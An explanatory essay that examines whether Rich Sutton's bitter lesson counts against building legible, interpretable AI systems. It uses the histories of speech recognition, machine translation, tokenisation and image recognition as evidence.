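# The bitter lesson as an argument against engineered legibility in AI design

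## What the bitter lesson says and how it is turned against legible design

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a domain. Rich Sutton named the claim in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) and argued for it from seventy years of AI research. Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error.

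Other people have used the lesson to argue against designing AI systems so that people can read how they work. They reason that readable systems depend on human ideas about the task, that methods built on such ideas are outperformed by methods that rely on computation, and that readable systems will therefore always perform worse than large neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. If this is right, readable design is useful for a few years at most, and people can understand AI only by studying opaque systems once they exist.

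### Sutton's essay

Sutton's argument starts with the cost of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Most researchers nevertheless work as though the computing power available to them will stay fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, massively more computation becomes available, and programs that can use it overtake those that can't.

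He condenses the history into four observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even holds it back.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

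Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Search means trying many possible moves or solutions and keeping the best, and learning means adjusting a program using data or experience. Sutton singles out these two methods because both seem to him to keep improving no matter how much computation they get.

Sutton gives three reasons why human knowledge can hold a program back. Time researchers spend on it is time not spent on general methods, they grow attached to the approach they have invested in, and the knowledge tends to complicate the program in ways that leave it less able to use more computation. Only the third reason is about the program itself, so an argument about which designs can scale has to rest on that one. Sutton also writes that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other" but that in practice they tend to.

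Sutton ends the essay by arguing that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that people should stop looking for simple ways to think about them, such as simple ideas about space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. He argues that these all belong to the outside world, whose complexity is endless, so designers should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture that complexity. He wants AI systems to make discoveries themselves rather than contain the ones people have already made.

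Even the methods Sutton counts as successes keep a little human-designed structure. He notes that modern vision networks still use certain invariances and convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole image. The roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed to this kind of built-in structure in a reply soon after the essay appeared.

### What the essay leaves out

Sutton's essay does not mention interpretability, transparency or explanation. The argument against readable design draws on two of its sentences. In the first, Sutton writes that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". If a system that people can follow must follow human patterns of thought, then readable design is an example of the mistake he describes. The second is about the irredeemable complexity of minds, and it seems to count against any attempt to describe in simple terms what a network has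 learned.

Both sentences can be read more narrowly, and the surrounding text supports that reading. Sutton's complaint is about what designers put into a system, which is separate from what people can understand of it. A system might discover a regularity by itself and still display it in a form that people understand.

Legibility is the degree to which a person can read from a system what it represents and why it produces an output. One system can have both legible and illegible parts. *Limits to legibility*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's search is easy to follow because it consists of sequences of board positions. The most important part of its reasoning, a neural network's estimate of how promising a position is, depends on a huge number of past games, and nobody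 can trace it back to them.

Engineered legibility is legibility that designers build into a system before or during training. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) calls much the same thing "intrinsic interpretability" and contrasts it with the interpretation of black-box models. In that second approach, explanation after the fact, researchers take a finished network and work out what its parts do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that such explanation was impossible. The bitter-lesson argument is usually made against engineered legibility. Someone can accept the argument in full and remain hopeful about explanation after the fact, as at least one of its best advocates does.

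### Three claims that often travel together

"Legible designs lose" can mean at least three things: that hand-designed structure loses, that readable representations lose, or that modular decomposition loses. An example shows how much these claims differ. Suppose a bank wants to predict whether loan applicants will repay, and it has ten years of loan records that include each borrower's transactions and the loan's outcome.

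The bank could ask its credit officers to write a scorecard that subtracts 40 points if debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income, adds 20 points for five years in the same job, and so on. This is hand-designed structure, because the officers chose the rules from their knowledge of lending.

Or the bank could train a network to turn the raw transactions into a short written summary, such as "irregular income, rent on time, borrowing rising", and then compute the chance of repayment from that summary alone. Training, rather than hand-written rules, determines what goes into the summary and how much each item counts. The summary is a readable representation, an intermediate state that a person can interpret directly.

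A third way is to split the work between two teams. One team's network converts the transactions into a list of 200 numbers, and the other team's network uses those numbers to estimate the chance of repayment. This is a modular decomposition, because the teams agree on the format of the list and build their parts separately. It may be no help to a loan officer, since nobody knows what the 137th number stands for.

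Finally, the bank could use end-to-end learning, training a single network to predict repayment from transactions and adjusting every part at once. In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) defines this as gradient-based learning applied to the system as a whole. Gradient-based learning changes all the adjustable numbers in small steps that reduce the error. Two years before Sutton's essay, Glasmachers argued that end-to-end learning wastes the modular design of neural networks, and he reported simple experiments in which it broke down completely.

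If the single network beats the scorecard, the bank learns something about its officers' rules, but nothing about the written summary, which contains none of those rules, or the two-team system, which was never legible. To test those, the bank would have to change one feature at a time while holding the data and computation fixed.

Historical systems seldom offer such a clean comparison, because many of them combined hand-written rules, readable intermediate results and separate modules. When one of them lost, the loss alone did not show which feature was responsible. Writers who generalise from these defeats tend not to separate the features. *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024) includes a lesson on the "supremacy" of end-to-end learning, and its examples are hand-made image features, self-driving software in separate modules, and the human games used to train the original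 AlphaGo. These are a hand-designed structure, a modular decomposition and a source of training data, and none of them isolates the effect of readability.

### The argument in premises

Laid out in full, the argument against legible design goes like this:

1. The methods that gain most from added computation win in the long run.
2. Making a system legible means building in human-chosen structure.
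3. Such structure limits how much a system gains from computation.

Therefore legible designs fall behind.

The conclusion follows only if "human-chosen structure" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. Sutton's history supports premise 3 for knowledge about the domain, such as rules of chess strategy or facts about the vocal tract. A designer may need to specify much less than that to make a system legible. In the loan example, the design required a written summary but didn't specify what it should contain. Whether that requirement hurts performance is a separate question from whether the officers' rules do.

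### Premise 1: do the methods that gain most from computation win?

This premise is empirical and rests on a track record. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether the lesson would still hold once AI systems do the research. Sutton called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not apply to the next seventy years. A fair test would look at many fields over decades, including those where data are scarce, goals are vague or conditions change.

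Several critics say the lesson does not hold in exactly those fields. Breunig (2025), in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, points out that Sutton's examples all have goals that are easy to score and inputs that are easy to record. He was responding to Ethan Mollick, a writer on AI in business, who had suggested that organisations able to define quality and supply enough examples could train AI agents on outcomes alone, even without understanding their own processes. Breunig doubts that many organisations can define quality that well. He adds that because computation costs money, a slightly less accurate system at a fraction of the price is often the better choice. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) confines the lesson to stable conditions with ample data. When conditions shift, the paper argues, human-imposed restrictions filter out patterns that will not last. These objections only limit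 where the premise applies, so a defender of the argument could accept them all and still expect legible designs to lose wherever data and computation are plentiful.

*Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) objects to the popular slogan "Scale Is All You Need", a cruder claim that grew up around the essay. Sutton does not hold that view, as his remarks on large language models show. These networks train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and many people cite his essay to justify building ever bigger ones. Sutton told Patel that it was "an interesting question" whether they are a case of the bitter lesson. They use massive computation, but they also take in lots of human knowledge, because people wrote the text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would add language models to his list of methods that lost out.

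Patel replied that a language model could be the starting point, with learning from experience added on top. Sutton answered that it has always been possible to start from human knowledge and scale up afterwards, but that in practice this has always turned out badly. He suggested that people get locked into the human-knowledge approach, but said he was speculating.

Sutton still held this position in July 2026, when he told a conference in Shanghai that researchers should look for the basic principles of intelligence and let agents discover the contents for themselves (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*). He is less dismissive of systems that combine a generative model with a way of checking its output. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* lists several that he considers capable of true discovery, including AlphaProof in mathematics and Claude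 Code in programming. Both check output that people can also read, either a formal proof or code.

Sutton sorts winning systems from losing ones by where their knowledge came from, which is awkward for the argument against legibility. He provisionally puts large language models on the losing side, although they are about as hard to read as any machine in existence. He also doesn't object to dividing a system into parts. The agent he described to Patel has four: a policy that selects actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component, and a model of what actions lead to. People chose these parts, but their contents are learned.

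### Premise 2: does legibility require human-chosen structure?

Premise 2 is partly definitional and partly empirical. The definition of legibility doesn't mention who chose the structure, so a single system whose readable parts came from general search or learning would refute the premise as a universal claim. Testing the premise means looking for such systems and measuring how much their designers had to specify.

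Search, one of the two methods Sutton recommends, is a partial counterexample because its steps are readable without anyone having made them so. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) provides another, from learning. In that work, an encoder translates a language model's internal states into a set of concepts, a decoder predicts the model's behaviour from those concepts, and the two are trained together end to end. With more data, the decoder became more capable and the concepts easier to interpret, although the paper also reports a plateau. The method explains an existing model, so it does not prove that a leading model could be built this way, but it does show legibility improving with scale, which premise 2 gives no reason to expect.

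In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) responds to skeptics who argue that the bitter lesson dooms proposals from interpretability research because they are highly customised. He replies that such proposals don't have to be highly customised. His example is how transformers, the networks behind current language models, keep track of word order. Researchers studied what the networks had learned, found the limits of the original scheme and replaced it with schemes that scale better, which helped to make today's very long inputs possible. This is a good defence of analysing networks, but it leaves open what happens when the system itself has to be readable.

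The most developed case against legible design is *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. It was a reply to the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, who hoped for AI made of something more intelligible than huge arrays of numbers. 1a3orn argues first that general intelligence probably requires a great many simple, uniform, connected units, since neither evolution nor engineering has produced it any other way. Second, among the systems of that kind known to be possible, arrays of numbers in a digital computer are the easiest to inspect. In a brain or in analogue hardware, even reading the strength of one connection could be a massive undertaking. Third, most of the difficulty of understanding such a system comes from its subject matter, since any model that predicted all human text as well as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading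 model at the time, would have to encode an understanding of the whole world, whatever its form. 1a3orn concludes that hopes for an easier alternative are "probably false" and calls such alternatives "fake options".

1a3orn does not claim to have proved the first step. The third is a confident prediction that nobody has been able to check, because no different kind of model does as well. 1a3orn is also hopeful about explaining models after they are trained. The post cites researchers who found single neurons for topics such as Pokémon, and others who edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

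Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, reaches a similar conclusion from theory and cites the bitter lesson. He thinks that a short, readable algorithm for intelligence may well exist, but that it would become unreadable as it learned. He bases this partly on Shane Legg's theorem that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about as complex. Wyeth labels the essay "intuitive speculation".

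Both writers make it hard to believe that a powerful system could be fully legible. But engineered legibility can have a more modest goal. The bank needs only the few considerations that decided one application, and an assurance that they did decide it, rather than everything its network has learned about spending habits. A system's total complexity puts no obvious limit on meeting that goal.

### Premise 3: does the structure limit the gain from computation?

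This premise is empirical too, and the easiest of the three to turn into an experiment. Researchers can train a system with the structure and one without it, at several sizes, and fit a scaling law to each. A scaling law is a formula for how error falls as computation, data or parameters grow. A common form is

$$L_{\text{free}} = aC^{-\alpha}, \qquad L_{\text{legible}} = bC^{-\beta},$$

where $L$ is the error, $C$ is the computation and the scaling exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast error falls.

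Sutton's pattern appears when the structure helps at first ($b < a$) but flattens the curve ($\beta < \alpha$). The unconstrained system then catches up at

$$C^* = (a/b)^{1/(\alpha-\beta)}.$$

With invented values of $a = 2b$, $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the legible system looks like the better idea below $2^{20}$, or about a million, units of computation.

If the exponents are equal, however, the legible system stays behind but does not fall further behind. Suppose it has 5 per cent more error at every scale and both exponents are 0.10. It then needs $1.05^{10}$, or about 1.63, times as much computation to draw level, however large both systems grow. If the price of computation halved every two years, that would amount to a delay of about seventeen months. So an experiment at one size cannot settle premise 3. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026),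 for instance, reports a "modest interpretability tax" at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but that result is compatible with equal or unequal exponents.

Few studies have measured the exponent. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) says that most of the debate over scale and structure has relied on assertion and isolated demonstrations. The review cites one direct test, in which Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fitted scaling laws to networks that predict physical forces. The exponent depended on the architecture, and the networks with built-in symmetries kept their advantage as they grew. Sutton lists symmetry among the things to leave out. The result concerns hand-designed structure and does not bear directly on readable representations. The review found no comparable measurement for models that work through language.

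## Speech recognition and machine translation

Speech recognition and machine translation have two of the longest records of learned parts replacing hand-built ones. Over about fifty years, engineers removed the hand-built parts one or two at a time, often reporting error rates before and after. The newer systems usually also used more data and faster computers, so removing the hand-built parts does not explain all of the improvement.

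### The classic speech pipeline

A typical speech recogniser of the 1990s had four components:

1. Acoustic features. The program cuts the recording into overlapping slices, about one every ten milliseconds, and describes each slice by a few dozen numbers that record how much energy it has at low and high pitches.
2. Phonemes. An acoustic model estimates how well each slice matches each phoneme, one of the forty or so sounds that distinguish English words.
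3. Pronunciation dictionary. A list written by people gives the phonemes of every word the program can recognise.
4. Language model. A table of how often words follow one another in a large body of text makes some word sequences more probable than others.

The program then searches for the word sequence $W$ that best explains the acoustic features $X$:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W \; P(X \mid W)\,P(W).$$

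The acoustic model and the dictionary supply $P(X \mid W)$, and the language model supplies $P(W)$. For example, "great ape" and "grey tape" consist of the same phonemes, so the dictionary can't separate them, but the language model will assign "grey tape" a higher probability after "a roll of".

People designed the features, chose the phonemes and wrote the dictionary. The parameters of the acoustic and language models came from data, so this pipeline was already partly learned.

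### The DARPA contest

Sutton's speech example starts with a competition in the 1970s sponsored by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. According to Sutton, systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to newer statistical systems that used hidden Markov models and much more computation. The published results don't fit this account well.

DARPA's programme, which ran from 1971 to 1976, aimed for a system that could handle connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and misunderstand fewer than 10 per cent of requests. Carnegie Mellon University built two of the finalists. Hearsay-II was a collection of separate programs, each handling one level of speech such as syllables, words or grammar, which wrote competing guesses on a shared "blackboard". Harpy compiled its knowledge into a single network of 15,000 nodes. That knowledge included a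 grammar, the possible pronunciations of each word, and rules for how sounds change where words meet. Every path through the network was a permitted sentence, such as "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", and Harpy searched for the path that best matched the sound.

These were the final results in 1976:

| System | Requests misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech | Average number of possible next words |
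|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5% | 28 | 33 |
| Hearsay-II | 9% or 26%, depending on the grammar | 85 | 33 or 46 |
| HWIM (Bolt Beranek and Newman) | 56% | 500 | 196 |
| SDC (System Development Corporation) | 76% | 92 | 105 |

Only Harpy clearly met the target. It was full of hand-written knowledge, and it used the least computation of the four systems when it ran, although compiling its network had taken thirteen hours.

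Harpy also lacked much of what made its predecessor Dragon statistical. Raj Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, traces Harpy's design to two earlier Carnegie Mellon systems. Hearsay-I relied on separate modules of expert knowledge and got 69 per cent of sentences wrong across a range of tasks. Dragon, which James Baker built around a Markov model in 1974, got 51 per cent wrong but ran five to ten times slower. Bruce Lowerre's 1976 thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, compares their design choices. Lowerre kept Dragon's single network but removed the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Reddy called the programme one of the few examples in AI where extra knowledge had made a system both faster and more accurate.

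Sutton's version has some support. Dragon beat Hearsay-I by doing more computation, and Hearsay-II's designers thought Harpy won partly because it could search more alternatives. They also credited Harpy's better rules for word boundaries and more thorough debugging. Harpy and Hearsay-II come closest to a controlled comparison, since they ran on the same task with the same test data. The two systems differed most in how they organised their knowledge, so Hearsay-II's defeat is better evidence against its modular decomposition than against using human knowledge.

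### From Markov models to neural networks

The statistical approach won later. At IBM, a group under Frederick Jelinek worked outside the DARPA programme and tried to avoid relying on narrow task grammars. The group used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of unseen states, such as the beginning, middle and end of a phoneme. Each state produces certain sounds with certain probabilities. IBM's researchers estimated these probabilities from recordings and transcripts instead of using hand-tuned scores and many hand-written rules, but they kept phonemes and the pronunciation dictionary.

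Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx, which Kai-Fu Lee completed in 1988, used Markov models. With a grammar that limited which words could follow which, it got about 4 per cent of words wrong on Resource Management, a DARPA test with a vocabulary of 997 words. Harpy had got 3 per cent wrong on a task with a similar vocabulary, but unlike Sphinx it needed sample sentences from each speaker. Lee described several of his improvements as adding knowledge to the Markov models. One was a set of special sound models for short, common words such as "the", which people tend to slur.

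Researchers next replaced the mixtures of bell curves that Markov-model systems had used to match slices of sound to states. Around 2010 they substituted a deep neural network and left most of the pipeline unchanged. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton and colleagues, 2012) collected results from four research groups. On Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations, the network cut the word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent with the same 309 hours of training speech. The older method needed about 2,000 hours to reach 18.6 per cent.

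Few transitions in either field are as well controlled as this one. But a Gaussian mixture contains no phonetic knowledge, so the method being replaced was a weaker general one. The human knowledge in the dictionary and the phoneme set remained useful.

### One network for the whole task

In 2015, Dario Amodei and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu built Deep Speech 2, which removed the phonemes, the dictionary and the Markov model together. The network took as input a picture of the sound's energy at each pitch over time. For each time slice, it gave a probability for every letter of the alphabet and for a blank. Training added up the probabilities of all the ways to spread the correct letters over the slices, so nobody had to mark where each sound began. A separate language model still helped choose the final words.

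The gain in accuracy was small at first. On the "clean" test set of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, Deep Speech 2 had a word error rate of 5.33 per cent. The researchers who released LibriSpeech earlier that year had reached 5.51 per cent with a conventional pipeline. They used about 960 hours of training speech, while Baidu used 11,940 hours to train Deep Speech 2.

The pipeline could still outperform a single network when both had the same data. In *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech* (2019), Lüscher and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University trained a pipeline with a neural acoustic model and a Markov model, and compared it with a network that turned sound directly into text. The pipeline made 15 per cent fewer errors on the clean test set and 40 per cent fewer on the harder one. Its advantage grew when they cut the training data to 100 hours. This is the short-term half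 of Sutton's pattern, in which built-in structure helps most when data are scarce.

OpenAI's Whisper (2022) was trained on far more data, 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. One part of its network encoded the sound and another wrote the text, so it did not use a separate language model. Its error rate on LibriSpeech's clean test set was 2.7 per cent, no better than wav2vec 2.0, a Meta network trained on LibriSpeech. On a range of other recordings, Whisper's error rate averaged 12.8 per cent, compared with 29.3 per cent for wav2vec 2.0. Whisper's advantage was therefore mostly in handling unfamiliar speakers and conditions, which testing on LibriSpeech alone would not have shown.

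Whisper is no longer among the most accurate speech recognition systems. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems on the same English recordings, with results updated to 27 March 2026. The best, from the Canadian company Cohere, averages 5.42 per cent error, while Whisper's third large version averages 7.44. The most accurate open systems tend to use a Conformer, a network that adds convolution to the transformer design to detect local patterns in sound. People chose that structure because of what they knew about speech. The systems differ in training data, so the ranking can't establish that the Conformer caused the improvement, but the added structure has clearly not prevented these systems from achieving high accuracy.

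Recognisers with even more built-in structure tend to be faster. Some assume that the words come in the same order as the sounds and step through the recording in that order. NVIDIA's Parakeet, which works this way, averages 6.05 per cent error and transcribes 3,390 seconds of audio per second, compared with 525 for Cohere's system on the same hardware. Size alone doesn't determine the ranking either, since Parakeet, with 0.6 billion parameters, beats a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral.

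Whisper did without a text-trained language model, but later systems have brought one back in a new form. Srivastav and colleagues count twelve open systems in which a large language model, already trained on text, writes the transcript from the encoded sound. *ParaASR* (2026) describes a newer system of this kind that predicts several pieces of text at once. In its developers' own tests on long audiobook recordings, the system had an error rate of 1.27 per cent, against 1.95 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR.

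### Translation: from rules to counts

The earliest translation programs contained dictionaries and grammar rules written by linguists. A mature rule-based system analysed the source sentence into a grammatical structure, converted that into one suited to the target language, and produced words from it. Systran, the best-known commercial system of this type, grew out of work in the 1960s.

In the late 1980s, IBM's speech researchers proposed dropping the rules and learning from translations. They used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which gave them more than 1.7 million pairs of matching English and French sentences. To translate a French sentence $f$, the system looked for the English sentence $e$ with the highest $P(e)\,P(f \mid e)$, which is the formula used for speech recognition with the French sentence in place of the sound.

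The difficulty was that nobody had marked which French word went with which English one. The simplest of the five models in Brown and colleagues (1993), *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, deals with this by allowing every possible link:

$$P(f \mid e) = \frac{\epsilon}{(l+1)^m}\prod_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=0}^{l} t(f_j \mid e_i).$$

Here $l$ and $m$ are the lengths of the English and French sentences, $\epsilon$ is a constant, $e_0$ is an empty word for French words with no English counterpart, and $t(f_j \mid e_i)$ is the probability that the English word $e_i$ translates as the French word $f_j$. Training starts with all the translation probabilities equal, calculates how likely each link between a French and an English word is, updates the probabilities from those links, and repeats. If "le pain" appears with "the bread" and "le vin" with "the wine", the link between "le" and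 "the" grows stronger with each repetition, which leaves "pain" to be linked with "bread".

In a 1993 DARPA evaluation, human judges scored IBM's statistical system, Candide, and the rule-based Systran on a scale from 0 to 1. Candide scored higher for fluency, 0.580 to 0.540, but Systran scored higher for adequacy, which measures how much of the meaning survived, 0.743 to 0.670.

### From words to phrases to networks

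Translating word by word handles idioms and word order badly. Phrase-based systems used the learned word links to collect matching pairs of short word sequences, then translated sequence by sequence. Koehn, Och and Marcu (2003), in *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation*, compared the two approaches on debates from the European Parliament. They used BLEU, an automatic measure of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The French-to-English score rose from 0.279 with IBM's fourth word-based model to 0.339 with phrases.

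They also tested a piece of linguistic knowledge directly by allowing only phrases that formed a grammatical unit, such as a noun phrase. Translation got worse because this restriction excluded useful sequences such as "there is". The result supports Sutton's argument more clearly than most of the historical examples do, because the researchers added a human-chosen restriction to an otherwise similar system and measured the harm.

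In a 2005 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Google's statistical system scored 0.513 BLEU for Arabic to English and Systran's rule-based system scored 0.108. The size of that gap is misleading. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) showed that BLEU could rank a rule-based system well below statistical ones, even when human judges thought it was as good or better, because the system's output differed more from the wording of the reference translation.

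Google's 2016 neural system replaced the phrase tables, the separate language model and the reordering rules with one large network. The key step was attention, which Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had introduced two years earlier. Attention lets a network weight the source words differently for each target word it produces, and the network learns word alignment as a by-product of learning to translate.

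Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, had people rate translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. From English to French, the average rating rose from 4.93 for the phrase-based system to 5.30 for the neural one, with human translators at 5.50. From Chinese to English, it rose from 3.69 to 4.26, with humans at 4.64. Google kept two hand-made adjustments in the search for the best sentence, which corrected the network's bias toward translations that were too short or skipped part of the source.

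### Language models as translators

The latest approach uses no dedicated translation system. A large language model translates on request, although much of its training text is in one language at a time. The main public comparison of translation systems is the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where professional annotators mark errors and give most translations a score out of 100.

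In 2024 the general models led by a modest margin. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet won in nine of eleven language pairs. From English to Czech it scored 91.2, compared with 84.3 for a dedicated neural translator from Charles University in Prague and 92.9 for a human translation. In a separate English-to-German test, language models did worse than the two best dedicated systems on punctuation, future tenses and some sentences with omitted words.

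The organisers chose harder texts in 2025, so scores from the two years aren't comparable. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs. Human translations were in the top group for only 6 of the 15 pairs that had them. Gemini scored 88.7 from English to Czech, above the human translation's 84.5, but its 77.6 from English to Icelandic was below the human translation's 87.5. In Maasai, which has little text to learn from, Gemini had the top score with only 9.8, and the organisers called the output largely unusable.

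Konstantin Dranch, a WMT25 co-author, concluded in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (2025) that commercial neural translation engines scored below large language models on every task. That is too broad if it means every language model. From English to Estonian, an online translation service that the organisers kept anonymous scored 60.2, above Claude 4 (53.0) but below Gemini (78.8).

Automatic scores again ranked systems differently from human judges. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation model from the Chinese company Tencent, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair in 2025 but did considerably worse with human judges. Kocmi and colleagues suspect its developers trained it on signals from similar automatic measures. For the next round, in late October 2026, WMT (2026) plans to have people rate nearly all submitted systems instead of using automatic scores to eliminate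 the weaker ones.

### Mel-frequency features

Even Whisper starts from a description of sound that people designed. It divides each slice into 80 frequency bands (128 in the third large version) and spaces them on the mel scale, which psychologists introduced in 1937 after asking listeners to judge differences in pitch. A common formula for converting a frequency $f$ in hertz to mels is

$$m = 2595 \log_{10}\!\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right).$$

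The step from 100 to 200 hertz covers about 133 mels, while the step from 5,000 to 5,100 hertz covers about 20. The features therefore give finer detail at low frequencies, where human hearing separates pitches best.

Later systems dropped part of this hand-designed stage. Markov-model systems further compressed the bands into about a dozen nearly independent numbers, because mixtures of bell curves worked better with those. Neural networks did better without this step. Deep Speech 2 also replaced the mel spacing with evenly spaced frequencies, but Whisper returned to mel spacing.

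Networks can also learn from the raw sound wave, as wav2vec 2.0 and the other "self-supervised" encoders do. These encoders learn mainly from recordings without transcripts. Srivastav and colleagues list fifteen open systems that use them, and the best ranks 53rd for English. Its developers at Meta were aiming for more than 1,600 languages, so the low rank may reflect that goal more than the input. Still, removing the human knowledge built into mel features has not yet produced the kind of win that Sutton's account suggests it should, perhaps because mel features discard little that a transcript needs and a network therefore gains little from replacing them.

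### Tokenisation and attempts to remove it

Text also has a fixed first stage. A language model receives tokens rather than letters. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a list that designers fix before training. Most developers build the list with byte-pair encoding, which Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted for translation in 2016. The method starts with single characters or bytes. It then repeatedly finds the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text and adds that pair to the list as a new token, until the list reaches a chosen size, often more than 100,000.

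The list of word pieces is only mildly hand-designed, since it comes from counting sequences in text rather than from linguists. But designers choose the procedure and the list's size, usually add rules about where words may be split, and then train the network on the result. The network can't change a bad split, so tokenisation is an exception to end-to-end learning. Tokenisation also hides spelling from the model and tends to split text into many more pieces when the language is rare in the counted data.

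The obvious alternative is to feed the model single bytes, the units in which computers store text. This makes sequences several times longer, so they take more computation to process. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer, which Pagnoni and colleagues published in December 2024, reduces that computation by grouping bytes into patches. A small network estimates how uncertain each next byte is, and a new patch begins where uncertainty is high. The large network works on whole patches, so predictable stretches take less computation. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, it matched the performance of Llama 3, a tokenised Meta model, with up to 50 per cent less computation when generating text. However, the small network is trained separately, so the grouping is still fixed before the main training starts.

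H-Net, which Hwang, Wang and Gu introduced in July 2025, learns the boundaries along with the rest of the model. It did better than a tokenised transformer given equal data and computation, and a version with two levels of grouping matched a tokenised transformer twice its size. The advantage was larger for Chinese, computer code and DNA, where the usual tokens fit poorly, and for DNA H-Net needed little more than a quarter of the data. Its lead also widened with more training data, as premise 3 of the argument against legible design would predict if tokenisation limits learning. But these models had around a billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

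In December 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released Bolmo, which it made by converting existing tokenised models of 1 and 7 billion parameters to work on bytes. The conversion used less than 1 per cent of the data normally used to train a model from scratch.

No leading developer appears to have announced a flagship model without a tokeniser. Open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 come with a published token list, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge business customers by the token, although pricing doesn't prove how a closed model works inside. Dropping tokenisers would mean giving up years of work tuning software and hardware for tokens, and nobody has published a comparison at the size of a leading model that would show whether the gain is worth it.

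## Computer vision and game playing

Sutton's other examples come from computer vision and board games. Both fields have long-running public contests, so it is often easier than in speech or translation to see which part of a system changed and how much the change improved performance.

### Hand-designed image features

Before 2012, most leading image-recognition programs worked in four stages:

1. Local features. The program takes thousands of small patches from a photograph and describes each by the directions of its edges. SIFT, which David Lowe introduced in 1999, divides a patch into a 4 × 4 grid and sorts the edges in each cell into eight directions, giving 128 numbers. HOG, a close relative from 2005, does much the same on a regular grid across the whole image.
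2. Coding. The program compares each patch with a set of typical patches and records how it matches or differs from them.
3. Pooling. The program combines these records over the whole image or large regions of it, which discards most of the information about exact positions.
4. Linear classifier. For each category, the program multiplies the pooled numbers by a set of weights and adds up the results. The category with the highest total wins.

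This pipeline was already partly learned, like the speech recognisers of the 1990s. People designed the edge counts and the pooling, while the typical patches and the classifier's weights came from data.

From 2010, an annual contest tested such programs on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Each team trained on the same set of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. The main measure was top-5 error, the share of test images for which a program's five guesses did not include the right category. The organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), gives errors of 28.2 per cent for the 2010 winner and 25.8 per cent for the 2011 winner, both of which used pipelines of the kind described above. In 2012 the best entry of this kind, from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2 per cent. The categories changed slightly between years, so the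 figures aren't strictly comparable, but progress with hand-designed features seems to have slowed.

### AlexNet

The Tokyo team came second in 2012 to Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who won with an error of 16.4 per cent, or 15.3 per cent with extra training images. Their network, now called AlexNet, took in raw colour values and learned all its features from the labels. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a design with 60 million parameters and five convolutional layers.

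The teams used the same training data, so it can't explain the ten-point gap. Computation may explain part of it, because AlexNet trained for days on two graphics processors and nobody gave the older pipelines comparable computing time. The result is still good evidence that hand-designed features were limiting recognition accuracy.

Sutton writes that early methods conceived of vision as a search for edges and that "today all this is discarded". However, AlexNet's first layer learned filters that mostly respond to edges at particular angles and to patches of colour. The designers of SIFT were right that edges matter. AlexNet's advantage was that its later layers could also learn how to use the edges, whereas the older pipeline had only coding and pooling at that stage.

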